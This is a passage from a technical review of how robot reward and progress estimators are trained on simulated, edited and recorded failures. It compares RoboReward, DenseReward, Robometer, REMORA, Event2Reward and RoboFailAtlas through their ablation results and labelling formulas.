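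Clipping videos and changing their instructions each introduce a false cue, which the other edit weakens. Without clipping, every original instruction from Open X-Embodiment would have a score of 5 and every generated one a lower score, so a model could simply learn to recognize generated wording. Lee and colleagues ask the language model to match the original's style, which should help, and clipped videos help further by pairing original instructions with low scores. But a clipped video may end with the arm in mid-movement, whereas a robot that has really failed may have let go and withdrawn. The relabelled videos weaken this cue by pairing normal endings with low scores.

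### RoboReward's accuracy

Lee and colleagues trained two versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with 20 off-the-shelf models from 2025. The table shows the mean absolute error of some of these models, in points on the five-point scale.

| Model | All groups | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
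| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before training | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Training clearly helped both model sizes, and the 8B model came first overall. However, its error ranged from 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks to 1.39 on a set in which two arms handle a towel.

The overall score is an equally weighted average over 23 groups. RoboArena counts as one group, although it supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 test examples. The other 22 consist of Open X-Embodiment demonstrations and edited versions of them. The overall score therefore mostly measures how well a model grades the kind of edited example that RoboReward trained on. The RoboArena score is a better measure of how well it grades real failures.

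GPT-5 mini's second place may also be partly an artefact, because it was used to help write and filter the edited examples. On RoboArena it was slightly less accurate than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B but still more accurate than GPT-5, so its role in building the data doesn't explain its whole lead over the larger model. Its average error of about 0.7 points also suggests that some wrong labels passed its filter and entered the training set, which no human checked.

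### Do the edited negatives help with real failures?

Lee and colleagues retrained the 4B model twice, first without clipped videos and then without any edited negatives. The second version was still trained on the original successful demonstrations and the RoboArena rollouts, which include real failures. In the table below, the middle column can be calculated from the other two because all 23 groups have equal weight.

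| Training data | All groups | Open X-Embodiment groups | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.85 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 1.09 | 0.813 |
| Without any edited negatives | 1.450 | 1.48 | 0.797 |

Both edits greatly reduced the error on the edited test examples, but neither noticeably changed it on real rollouts. Even without edited negatives, training lowered the 4B model's error on RoboArena from 0.929 to 0.797.

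Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from RoboArena alone are not enough for a general-purpose model, because they come from one type of robot. This is plausible, but the ablation can't establish it. Without the edited negatives, every Open X-Embodiment training video had a score of 5, so the model could have learned that footage from those robots always shows a success. That would produce large errors on the edited test examples even if the model could recognize a real failure by the same robots. A fairer test would use real failed rollouts from several of the Open X-Embodiment robots.

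## Generating physical failures in simulation

A simulator can produce states that are missing from a successful recording and that editing the recording can't add. A developer reruns the task with one change, such as a different wrist angle while the robot carries a cup, and the physics engine computes what happens next. The cup may slide out of the gripper, hit the edge of the table and roll away. A program can then use the simulator's object positions to find the frame in which the cup left the gripper, and lower the progress labels from that frame on.

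### Earlier failure generators

Researchers first used this idea to rank attempts. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduced D-REX, which makes a policy worse by mixing random actions into its behavior, ranks the resulting attempts by how much noise was added, and learns a reward from the ranking. Nobody has to label the attempts, but the ranking doesn't show when an attempt went wrong.

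*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay et al., 2024) replaced random noise with seven specific failures. Its generator edits the key poses that a scripted robot passes through in the RLBench simulator. It can leave out the command to close the gripper, loosen the grip shortly after a grasp, shift a pose, rotate a pose, block a necessary rotation, change the order of the actions or send the arm to the wrong object. Applying it to 79 tasks produced about 49,000 image-question pairs. Each answer is a yes or no for success, and a no includes a short explanation, such as a wrong roll angle. The data is suitable for training a model to explain failures, but it contains no measure of how much progress remains.

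In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) add corrections to simulated failures. They perturb one stage of a run in the ManiSkill simulator and look for a movement that would bring the arm back on course. They then replay the run with this correction and keep the correction only if the robot now completes the task. Their labels also name the type of failure, but don't include a progress value.

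### How DenseReward produces each outcome

*DenseReward* (Fang, Dong et al., 2026) labels every frame of a simulated failure with a number from 0 to 1. Its main pipeline runs in the Isaac Sim simulator and starts by placing an object and a container at random positions on a table. A grasp-prediction network proposes up to 50 ways to hold the object. A motion planner then looks for one the arm can reach without a collision and plans the full movement.

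The movement has five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. A program detects some of the boundaries from the simulator's state. The grasp phase begins when the gripper touches the object, the lift phase when the object leaves the table, and the place phase when the gripper comes within a set distance of the target. Each outcome then requires a different change to the run:

| Outcome | Change to the run | Progress label | Isaac Sim episodes |
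|---|---|---|---|
| Success | None | Rises throughout | 2,303 |
| Collision | Collision avoidance switched off | Rises until the collision, then decays | 2,511 |
| Miss | Grasp target offset | Rises until the failed grasp, then decays | 2,603 |
| Fall | Random rotations while moving the object | Rises until the drop, then decays | 2,295 |
| Jitter | Small random noise on the joints at every step | Scaled down throughout | 2,514 |
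| Recovery | Collision, then a new plan | Rises, dips, then rises again | 255 |

The fall runs are the clearest improvement on reversed video. The object twists out of a closed gripper and falls under gravity, and the label peaks at the moment it drops. Duan and colleagues produced slips by loosening the grip instead, so an estimator trained on those slips could learn to treat opening fingers as the sign of a drop and miss objects that slide out of a closed gripper.

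The label for a missed grasp is more debatable, since Nie and colleagues don't count closing the gripper on nothing as a setback. A falling label makes more sense once the arm moves away with the gripper empty.

The jitter label mixes progress with quality. Fang and colleagues want to penalize inefficient motion, so a jerky run that finishes the task gets a lower score than a clean one, even though both leave the object in the container. If a system declares success when the estimate passes a high threshold, training the estimator on these labels could leave a finished task unrewarded.

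In a recovery, the label falls when the arm collides with something and starts rising again once the arm has cleared the obstruction. The procedure doesn't generate trajectories in which the robot drops a cup on the way to the container and goes back for it. But the trained estimator can sometimes handle other kinds of recovery. In one real-robot example, its output fell after the robot failed to grasp a ball and rose again when the robot succeeded.

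### Checking that the intended failure happened

A perturbation doesn't always cause a failure. If the pipeline offsets the grasp target slightly, the gripper may still catch the object. Unless the pipeline checks the outcome, this run would enter the dataset as a miss, with a progress label that starts to fall just as the robot gets a good grip, and the estimator would learn to treat a successful grasp as a setback.

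Fang and colleagues therefore check each run against its intended outcome. In a miss, the object's position and orientation must barely change. In a fall, the object must first stay above a minimum height during transport, which rules out runs where the robot only dragged it. A collision run must include a real collision or a displaced object, and the robot must not have lifted the object successfully. In successes and recoveries, the robot must lift the object and leave it close to the container. If a run fails a check, the pipeline discards it and tries again with a new starting arrangement or perturbation.

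These checks make the labels more reliable, but they also remove messy failures. A gripper that misses a cup and knocks it over would fail the test for a miss because the cup moved. A robot that bumps a cup it is already carrying into a shelf would fail the test for a collision. Policies can make both mistakes, so the filtered runs may contain too few examples of them for training an estimator.

Lin and colleagues use a looser test, keeping a perturbed run if the task eventually fails. This includes delayed failures, such as a poor grasp that holds during the lift and slips later. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) perturbs successful demonstrations in reconstructed scenes and uses a stricter test, which requires two simulators to agree on the labels and the final state to be stable.

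The discarded runs could also be useful. If a robot rotates its wrist sharply but keeps hold of the cup, the run contains the same perturbation as one where the cup falls. Labeling that run with rising progress would teach the estimator that the rotation itself isn't the failure.

### What the ablation shows

The full dataset has 26,579 episodes and about 7.6 million labelled frames. Of these episodes, 12,481 come from Isaac Sim, 9,287 from RoboSuite and 1,825 from LIBERO, all of which are simulators. The remaining 2,986 are real recordings from DROID, a public robot dataset, and about half of those are failures. The 255 simulated recoveries make up 1% of the total. A recovery has to pass more checks than a simple failure, which may be one reason there are so few.

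To measure the value of the failures, Fang and colleagues trained a second model without any failed trajectories. They tested both on held-out episodes from the same dataset. The other two rows in this table show models they did not train, on the same benchmark:

| Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| DenseReward, with failures | 0.0809 |
| DenseReward, without failures | 0.1312 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.230 |
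| Qwen3-VL 4B, the starting model | 0.289 |

Including the failures lowered the error by 38%. But the model trained without them closed about three quarters of the gap between the starting model and the full one, and its error was well below RoboReward's. So most of DenseReward's lead over other models on this benchmark doesn't depend on failure data. Much of that lead probably comes from training on the same scenes, tasks and labelling scheme as the test.

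The effect of the failures themselves is also hard to interpret, because the test set contains failures labelled by the same rules. Suppose a robot drops a cup when the progress label is 0.6, and the label then decays evenly to 0 by the end of the run. An estimator that misses the drop and stays at 0.6 has an average error of 0.3 over those frames. One that detects the drop, immediately lowers its estimate to 0.3 and stays there still has an average error of 0.15, because it doesn't follow the decay. Training on failures teaches an estimator both to recognize a drop and to reproduce this curve, and the ablation can't separate the two effects.

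The amount of data could also explain the result. Explicit failures make up about 56% of the episodes, so removing them leaves a much smaller training set unless more successes replace them. The explicit failures also include the real ones from DROID, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of simulated failures. A better comparison would keep the number of episodes fixed and report the error separately for frames after a failure.

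On DROID footage, the full model's error was 0.259, about three times its error on Isaac Sim. This is still less than half the starting model's error of 0.532, but it means the overall error of 0.081 mostly reflects performance in simulation.

In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) independently tested the released DenseReward model on 2,951 attempts by an existing robot policy in another simulator, RoboTwin. About 70% of these attempts failed, through the policy's own mistakes rather than scripted perturbations. DenseReward's progress error was 0.336, versus 0.254 for RoboReward 4B, which had trained mostly on edited successes. A model that Zhao and colleagues trained on their own data had an error of 0.096.

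This result counts against the idea that physically simulated failures are enough to make an estimator general. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the failure data, because RoboTwin has different tasks and Zhao and colleagues use different progress labels. DenseReward did better at separating successful endings from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.64 compared with 0.54 for RoboReward 4B (0.5 is chance). AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is less sensitive to the choice of label curve.

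### Do physical failures add anything to reversed video?

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. In simulation, they interrupted expert demonstrations with bursts of random actions. Some runs ended after the random actions, while in others the robot rejoined the demonstration at a later point. They had no simulator state for real videos, so they reversed parts of the footage instead.

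They then trained a version of their estimator without the simulated failures and recoveries but kept the reversed video. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, policies learned from scratch with each version's estimates as their only reward. Without the simulated failures, there was substantially more reward hacking, in which policies got high estimates by hovering near an object or lining it up with the target without finishing the task.

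This is better evidence that training on physical failures helps than DenseReward's ablation, because copying a label curve doesn't improve an estimator's score on this test. The result also makes sense, because random actions can leave the gripper close to an object it has failed to grasp, which a reversed success doesn't show. But the experiment removed failures and recoveries together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

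Even with these methods, simulated footage differs from real footage. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead perturbs a robot's actions and uses a world model to generate video of the outcome. *FailureGen* (2026) inserts motion from a recorded failure into a successful run and also uses a world model to generate the video. Generated video may look more realistic than simulator footage, but it lacks the exact object positions that make labelling easy in a simulator. Li and colleagues use several automatic verifiers to check the generated outcomes.

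### Which phase to perturb, and how strongly

The phase in which a failure occurs determines how much progress the robot can lose. A missed grasp happens early, so it mainly provides examples at low progress values, while an object falling during transport provides examples at higher values. None of DenseReward's perturbations specifically targets the placing phase. It would be valuable to add one in which a cup lands on the rim of the container and tips out, since an overestimate that close to the end could trigger the reward for finishing.

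One way to choose the mix of failure types is to look at how policies fail. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) ran an existing policy on 92 RLBench tasks and classified three failures per task by hand. The overall mix of failure types was similar to the mix in their generated data. This is a useful check, although two failures of the same type can still look very different on video.

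The strength of a perturbation is also difficult to choose. If it is too weak, the robot often succeeds anyway, and if it is too strong, the arm moves so strangely that an estimator can recognize the perturbation without looking at the object. Lin and colleagues draw position shifts from a range of ±0.1 and rotations from ±1 radian (about 57 degrees). After filtering, their cube-picking data had 15,870 entries from horizontal shifts but only 189 from rotations, possibly because the rotated gripper often still picked up the cube. Counting the failures of each type that remain after filtering is useful because even a balanced set of perturbations can produce a very unbalanced dataset.

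The strength of a perturbation is also a poor basis for the label. A grasp that is off by two centimeters can ruin an attempt, while a ten-centimeter detour in open space may have almost no effect. D-REX assumes that performance falls as noise increases, and *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) cautions that this may not hold in more complex settings. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) estimated the relationship between noise and performance instead of assuming it, and outperformed D-REX by an average of 87.5% on three robotics tasks. With a simulator, a builder can avoid much of this problem by labelling what happened to the object.

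### How fast progress should fall after a drop

There are at least four ways to label the frames after a robot drops an object:

| Label after the drop | What determines it | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Decays over the following frames | A preset curve | Fang and colleagues |
| Falls at once to the share of steps still complete | The state of the task | Zhao and colleagues |
| Changes with the distances from gripper to object and object to goal | Where the object and gripper are | Schroeder and colleagues |
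| Must be lower than before, with no exact value | The order of the two states | Nie and colleagues |

With gradual decay, the label keeps falling even if nothing else changes. A cup that lies still on the table may look the same one second and three seconds after the drop, but the two frames get different labels. DenseReward's input is the current frame and two earlier ones, so it often can't include the drop. The estimator then has to predict a value in between or rely on another cue, such as how far the arm has moved since. This brings back some of the dependence on elapsed time that failure data should remove.

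Slow decay also weakens the penalty for the action that caused the drop. In the earlier change-reward example, that action received −0.303 because the estimate fell at once from 0.6 to 0.3. If the estimate falls by 0.01 per step instead, the same action receives only −0.016. Later actions receive most of the penalty, and these may include a sensible attempt to pick the cup up again.

Distance labels avoid the preset curve, but a shorter distance doesn't always mean more progress. A cup meant for a shelf may be closer to its goal on the floor directly below than it was on the table, and a cup lying on its side in the right place has a distance of zero. If a builder also rescales each run by its own smallest and largest distances, the moment a failed attempt came closest to the goal gets a label of 1, however far away it was.

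How far the label should fall depends on what the robot can still do. A robot can often pick up a cup that has fallen onto the table. DenseReward's prompt nevertheless gives a dropped object as an example of an irreversible failure, and *Robometer* (2026), another robot reward model, groups drops with spills as irreversible. To check whether a drop is recoverable, the builder can run the motion planner again in simulation from the state after the drop. If the planner finds a workable grasp and path, the robot has lost the progress it made by lifting and moving the cup but can still finish the task.

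Even when the robot can't recover the object, a progress label of zero may be too low. Nie and colleagues describe a real attempt to put two shoes in a box, in which the robot places the first shoe and then drops the second outside. The second shoe is still outside when the recording ends, but the first is in the box, so a label that decays to zero would erase the progress made with the first shoe.

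## Labelling progress in recorded failures and recoveries

The recording of the two shoes comes from a real robot, so it has no simulator state showing when the second shoe left the gripper or how much of the task remained. The formula t/T can't provide this information either, because its labels always end at 1.

Scaling the formula down doesn't help, because the labels still rise after a failure. Suppose the recording has 200 frames, the robot drops the second shoe at frame 150, and an annotator gives the attempt a partial credit of 0.5 because one shoe is in the box. If the labels rise evenly to 0.5, they go from 0.375 at frame 150 to 0.5 at the last frame.

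A single success or failure label avoids these false numbers, but it doesn't record when the robot lost progress. An attempt in which the robot never touched a shoe gets the same label as one in which it dropped the second shoe just above the box.

Some earlier reward models used failures in roughly this way, as contrastive examples. They were trained to score failed videos below successful ones, without any labels within the videos. Nie and colleagues cite Video-Language Critic as an example. Adapt2Reward (2024) also grouped failed videos by similarity and learned a separate prompt for each group.

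Four systems from 2026 get more out of recorded failures, and they need different amounts of annotation:

| System | Annotations for a failed or imperfect attempt | What the model learns about a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | Its outcome | The attempt is worse than a successful one |
| REMORA | Start and end of each stage and each error | Progress falls at a set rate during the error |
| Event2Reward | Type of event, its interval and the states to compare | Progress is lower after the drop than before it |
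| RoboFailAtlas | Steps complete at up to 16 moments | Progress falls by the share of steps undone |

### Ranking whole attempts

Judging which of two attempts is better is often easier than scoring each one. *Robometer* uses such trajectory preferences for failures and keeps time-based progress labels for successes.

During training, the model receives an instruction and two videos. Each video has eight frames, so a video's length can't serve as a clue to its quality. A vision-language model processes both videos, and three small output networks use the result. One estimates progress at each frame of the first video, another estimates whether the task is complete at each of those frames, and the third estimates which video is better. The total loss is a plain sum:

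L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

The preference loss L_pref is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the better video. It is 0.11 when q is 0.9, 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 2.30 when q is 0.1. The progress loss L_prog divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and compares the estimate with t/T. The success loss L_succ penalizes wrong judgments about whether the task is complete.

The training pairs come from three sources:

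- Two attempts at the same task with different outcomes, such as a demonstration and a failure. The failure gets no frame-by-frame progress labels.
- Two videos of different tasks. The one that doesn't match the instruction is the worse video, and its progress label is 0 throughout.
- A successful clip and a rewound version of it. The rewound version is the worse video, and its labels fall over the reversed part.

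The only falling progress labels come from reversed video, with one possible exception that *Robometer* describes inconsistently. It says in one place that RoboArena's partial-credit scores are used to label the last frame of an attempt, and in another that they are used only to decide which of two attempts is better. Either way, no label marks when a real drop in progress happens.

The preference loss also doesn't directly lower the progress estimate, because the two outputs have separate networks on top of a shared one. A model could learn that the attempt with the dropped shoe is worse and still produce a rising progress curve for it. Preferences help only if the visual features that separate good attempts from bad ones are also useful for estimating progress.

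This approach makes a large training set possible. The set, RBM-1M, has about 1.06 million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, though some recordings are different camera views of the same attempt. About 140,000 come from datasets that mix successes with failures. Nearly three quarters of those are simulated, including about 72,000 from the FailSafe generator. The real ones include policy evaluations from RoboArena and AutoEval and autonomous rollouts from the SOAR dataset.

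Simple outcome labels can still be wrong. A vision-language model had labelled the SOAR rollouts, and many had an impossible task, a task already under way in the first frame, or the wrong outcome label. *Robometer* used another model to filter the rollouts and discarded 45% of them.

Successful recordings also needed some work because operators often keep recording after finishing the task. For each data source, the developers spent about two minutes watching ten recordings and marking when the task was done, then set a single cutoff for the whole source. Where the delay between finishing the task and stopping the recording varied too much, they used the recordings only in comparisons.

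### What failed attempts add to the rankings

*Robometer* tests the effect of failure data fairly directly. The developers trained one model on progress labels alone, a second on progress labels and preferences without failed attempts, and a third on both with failed attempts included. They ran this comparison on a small scale in the LIBERO simulator and again with the full dataset, testing the models from the second run on robots in new scenes at three universities.

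| Training | LIBERO ranking | LIBERO gap | New scenes ranking | New scenes gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failures | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking score measures how well the final estimates rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. It is the share of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the share in the wrong order (Kendall's τ). If there are no ties, the three models' scores in the new scenes correspond to about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs in the right order. The gap is the average difference between the final estimates for successes and failures.

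Adding failed attempts to the training data improved the ranking in all six robot setups that make up the new scenes. But training on preferences without any failed attempts had already produced most of the total gain. Those preference pairs came from rewound videos and mismatched instructions, so edited successes accounted for much of the benefit.

In LIBERO, the failures contributed more than the preferences. But this was an easier test of the failures, because the developers created them the same way for the training and test tasks, by adding random noise to the actions in successful demonstrations. Adding 1,929 failures to 1,709 demonstrations also more than doubled the training set, so the test doesn't separate the effect of failures from the effect of having more data.

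Another ablation removed one kind of pair at a time. In the new scenes, the ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.48 without rewound pairs, to 0.56 without mismatched instructions and to 0.59 without pairs of different quality. In LIBERO, removing the pairs of different quality lowered the score by only 0.03, whereas leaving out failures in the first experiment had lowered it by 0.18. Both experiments suggest that recorded failures help, but they evidently didn't remove the same thing, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

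*Robometer*'s model processes the two videos together when it compares them. A common alternative is to score each video separately and train the model to score the better one higher. When *Robometer* tested this alternative, the ranking score in the new scenes dropped from 0.64 to 0.33. The paper suggests that processing both videos together helps because the model can compare them directly.

These rankings use only the final estimate, so they don't show whether the estimate falls at the right moment. In one attempt the developers show, though, the estimate rises as the robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and falls sharply when the robot drops it. The model may have learned to lower its estimate mainly from rewound clips, because the labels on real failures never fell.

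### Turning marked errors into falling targets

Wang and colleagues, who built REMORA, use the timing of each error. Their ReSTEP dataset has 3,156 recordings of two warehouse tasks, totalling about 15.7 hours. In one task, a robot centres a parcel, flips it to show the label and pushes it away. In the other, it takes a medicine bottle from a bin, turns it until a camera can read the code and places it in a basket.

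Annotators marked where each stage of the task begins and ends, and the frames in which something goes wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object.

| Source | Recordings | With mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels, operator demonstrations | 1,953 | 18 |
| Bottles, operator demonstrations | 959 | 66 |
| Bottles, policy with operator corrections | 244 | 179 |

Mistakes occur in only 7% of the ordinary bottle demonstrations, where an operator controls the robot throughout, compared with 73% of the recordings in which a policy acts and an operator steps in when needed. Letting a policy act is therefore a much more efficient way to collect mistakes, and the operator's correction provides a recovery in the same recording.

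As in SARM, each stage has a fixed share of the total progress, here estimated from recordings without mistakes. The target rises evenly until an error begins. It then falls by β per frame, and after the error it rises by α⁺ per frame:

β = min(α, v/L)

α⁺ = (B − (v − βL)) / (d − c)

Here v is progress just before the error, α is how fast the target was rising, and L is the length of the error in frames. The error ends at frame c, and the stage ends at frame d with progress B. Taking the smaller of α and v/L keeps the target from falling below zero.

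Suppose a robot drops a bottle when v is 0.5 and the target has been rising by 0.01 per frame. The annotator marks an error of 20 frames, and the stage ends 80 frames after the error, when the target is 0.7. Here v/L is 0.5/20 = 0.025, which is more than 0.01, so β is 0.01. The target falls by 20 × 0.01 = 0.20 during the error, to 0.30. It then rises by 0.40 over the next 80 frames, or 0.005 per frame.

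The size of the fall depends on how long the error lasts, not on how much work the robot lost:

| Length of the marked error | Target after the error | Rise per frame afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 frames | 0.45 | 0.0031 |
| 20 frames | 0.30 | 0.0050 |
| 50 frames | 0 | 0.0088 |

A bottle that slips out and rolls away may take only five frames to fall, so the progress target would drop by 0.05. A robot that spends 50 frames closing its gripper on nothing would lose all its progress, even though it wasn't holding anything. The target can also fall below the current stage's starting value, as if the robot had undone an earlier stage that is still complete.

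Real errors in the dataset usually lower the target less than the one in this example. The bottle recordings average about 580 frames with stage labels, so the target typically rises by about 0.0017 per frame. The average error in these recordings lasts 55 frames, or 1.8 seconds, and would lower the target by about 0.09. That is a small drop if the bottle is back in the bin and the robot has to start over.

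The recovery part of the target has a similar weakness. It again depends partly on elapsed time, and it starts rising as soon as the marked error ends, even if the bottle is still lying on the table. If the robot needs 40 of the 80 frames to get back to the bottle, half of the regained progress comes before the new grasp. The slope also depends on when the stage will end, so two identical scenes can have different labels because one robot was slower afterwards.

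This scheme is possible because all the ReSTEP recordings end in success. If the robot never finishes the stage, the progress labels have no endpoint to rise towards during the recovery. Applying the scheme to the shoe recording would require another rule for the frames after the drop.

Wang and colleagues describe the targets as a proxy built from the annotations, and they provide the stage and error labels separately so that others can build different targets. These labels seem like the most useful part of the dataset for someone who doesn't accept the duration rule.

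### Choosing between two plausible estimates

Scenes at different stages of the task can still look alike to an estimator trained on these targets. For example, a bottle in the gripper may be on its way to the camera or already scanned. To handle this, Wang and colleagues have REMORA output a probability for each of 201 progress values and keep a memory of earlier frames.

Suppose the model gives a 52% probability to values around 0.3 and 48% to values around 0.7. The median is near 0.3, but a small shift in the probabilities moves it to 0.7. REMORA instead picks the peak of the distribution closest to its previous estimate. If that estimate was 0.32, it stays with the peak at 0.3. The estimate can still fall after a drop if the distribution has a peak at a lower value. However, an estimator on the wrong peak may stay there as long as that peak exists.

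On the bottle task, using peak selection instead of the median of the same model's output lowered the mean absolute error by 45.3%, from 0.060 to 0.033. The test set had 120 recordings, 25 of them with errors. On the parcel task, where only one of 196 test recordings had an error, the median was slightly better.

Wang and colleagues suggest that peak selection is particularly useful when errors make progress ambiguous. The difference between the two tasks fits that explanation, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and the results don't separate the 25 recordings with errors from the other 95. SARM, an older model trained on the same targets, had an error of 0.035 on the bottle task. Peak selection moved REMORA from well behind SARM to slightly ahead of it, and may mostly have fixed a problem with reading a single number from REMORA's distribution.

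This experiment also doesn't measure the value of the error labels, because both versions used the same model, trained on the falling targets. To measure it, someone would have to retrain REMORA with targets that keep rising through the errors and compare the two models on the same mistakes.

### Requiring only a lower estimate after a drop

Nie and colleagues' Event2Reward model learns time-based labels from successful attempts that have no annotated events. For attempts with setbacks or stalls, it learns only how progress in some frames compares with progress in others, so no one has to choose a progress value for the state after a drop.

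The dataset contains 72,592 real-robot recordings, selected from about 99,000 in public sources. About 47,000 of these are failures, and another 7,700 are successes with a stall or a setback. Each annotation gives the type of event, the stretch of video where it happens, a reference state for comparison and, if the robot recovers, the recovered state.

| Event | Example | No penalty if the estimate is |
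|---|---|---|
| Stall | A fork stays on the table through repeated grasp attempts | Within 0.02 of the reference |
| Setback and recovery | A banana falls onto the counter and the robot picks it up again | Below both the earlier and the recovered state, by a margin |
| No further progress | The robot holds a roll of tape outside a drawer until the recording ends | No higher than the reference |
| Setback without recovery | A carrot falls beside a cup and stays there | At least 0.1 below the reference |

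For a setback with a recovery, the loss on each frame after the drop is a squared hinge:

ℓ = max(0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²

Here p is the estimate for the dropped state, p_before and p_after are the estimates before the drop and after the recovery, and m is the margin. Suppose the model estimates 0.60 before the drop, 0.50 with the banana on the counter and 0.55 after the recovery, and the margin is 0.1. The estimate for the dropped state is lower than the other two, but it is below p_after by only 0.05, which is less than the margin. The expression inside the brackets is 0.50 − 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.05, so the penalty is 0.05², or 0.0025.

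If the estimate had kept rising to 0.65, the penalty would be 0.04, which is 16 times as large. The penalty is zero when the estimate is 0.45 or lower. Training treats the two reference estimates as fixed in this loss, so the loss lowers the estimate for the dropped state but doesn't raise the others.

The margin also shrinks near the start of a task. It is never more than half the lower reference estimate, because a state can't be 0.1 below a reference of 0.05 on a scale that starts at zero. Nie and colleagues don't make this adjustment for setbacks without recovery, so a small penalty can remain even when the estimate is zero.

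This loss doesn't depend on how long the drop lasts, which avoids the main problem with REMORA's targets. It also doesn't require the estimate to keep falling while the banana lies still, as a decaying label would. However, it doesn't determine how far the estimate should fall. In the banana example, estimates of 0.45 and 0.05 both have zero loss. A banana that lands next to the cup and one that rolls off the counter could therefore get the same estimate, unless the model has learned the difference from successful attempts.

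### Why relative labels need a scale

Nie and colleagues tested whether the comparisons are enough on their own. They took a model already trained on time-based labels, continued its training in three ways, and tested each version on recordings from the LIBERO simulator.

| Labels in the continued training | Required relations satisfied | Average range of estimates within an attempt |
|---|---|---|
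| Time-based labels only | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Relations only | 58.9% | 0.002 |
| Both | 54.5% | 0.510 |

When trained with relations only, the model satisfied the most relations, but its estimates were almost zero everywhere. The loss formulas help explain this, because an estimate of zero in every frame satisfies the conditions for a stall and for no further progress. It also satisfies the condition for a setback with recovery, since the margin shrinks to zero along with the references. Only an unrecovered setback still incurs a penalty, of just 0.01 per frame. The loss also doesn't reward the model for giving a finished task a high score.

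The time-based labels prevent this collapse because successful attempts have to reach 1. An estimator trained on both kinds of label kept most of the original range and satisfied 13 percentage points more relations than one trained on time-based labels alone. Policies trained with its estimates learned faster than those trained with estimates from either kind of label alone, or from time-based labels combined with trajectory preferences.

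In a test on 46 attempts with unrecovered setbacks, even the combined model failed to satisfy nearly half of the required relations. Training with this loss therefore makes estimated progress more likely to fall after a drop, but this is far from certain. These models used a smaller, simulated training set than the full Event2Reward model did, so the full model may do better.

Recorded recoveries are also rare, even though a relation that includes a recovered state gives the model more information than one without it. Setbacks with recovery made up only about 3.5% of the frames processed in the full model's joint training on rollouts, compared with 23.5% for attempts that made no further progress. Recoveries were similarly rare in DenseReward's simulated data.

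Annotating a large collection this way takes a lot of work, but adapting the finished model to a new task takes little. For each real-robot task, Nie and colleagues used five successful attempts and five imperfect ones, and marking the events in the imperfect ones took about a minute.

### Counting the steps that are still complete

Zhao and colleagues use a checklist to assign a progress value to each failure. Their RoboFailAtlas dataset contains 124,354 rollouts of an existing policy in two simulators, about 86,000 of them failures. The detailed annotations cover 29,500 rollouts across 50 tasks. They label progress from the images and the robot's recorded movements, so the same method could work on recordings of real robots.

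Each task has a fixed list of phases, and each phase has a list of steps. At a given moment, progress is:

A = (1/P) × Σ (steps complete and still valid in phase p) / (steps in phase p)

The sum covers all P phases. If a later event undoes a step, that step no longer counts.

The shoe task could have one phase for each of the two shoes, with two steps per phase: lift the shoe and put it in the box. When the robot is carrying the second shoe, the first phase is complete and the second is half complete, so A = (2/2 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75. If the shoe falls outside the box, lifting it no longer counts, and A drops to (2/2 + 0/2)/2 = 0.50. The first phase still counts as complete because letting go of an object in the right place doesn't undo the step. If the robot picks up the second shoe again, A returns to 0.75.

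This gives a sensible value in the case that a label decaying to zero handled badly. A stall gets a flat label without a special rule, because waiting or trying again doesn't complete a step. The label at a given moment depends only on evidence from that moment or earlier, as Zhao and colleagues require, whereas REMORA's recovery slope depends on how much longer the robot will take.

The result depends on how someone divides the task into phases. In a block-handover task with four phases, the first arm takes control of the block, presents it, hands it over and leaves the second arm to place it. The handover has two steps, and the other phases have one each. When the second arm is holding the block but the transfer isn't stable yet, progress is (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 0)/4 = 0.625. Splitting the handover into two phases would change this number even if the robot did the same thing.

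A drop can also reset progress to 0. In one recording, one arm hands a microphone to the other, the microphone then falls, and progress goes from 1 at frame 440 to 0 at frame 480. That is reasonable if the robot has to start again. But the label would also be 0 if the microphone had fallen out of both arms' reach, so the checklist measures completed work rather than the chance of finishing.

The labels are fairly coarse. Each rollout has at most 16 scoring points, so in a 600-frame rollout they would be about 40 frames apart. A robot could drop an object and pick it up again between two scoring points without affecting the progress labels. Small movements towards an object don't count, so the estimate may stay flat for much of a successful approach. A developer could add more steps to the list, but the annotator would then have to judge each one.

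The simulator's success label is separate from the progress label, and the two can conflict. In one rollout, the simulator reported success while the robot was still holding a piece of bread that it was supposed to put in a pan. The progress label was two thirds because the images didn't show the bread resting in the pan. Keeping the labels separate prevents a lenient success check from giving an incomplete task a progress label of 1.

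### Does naming the failure help?

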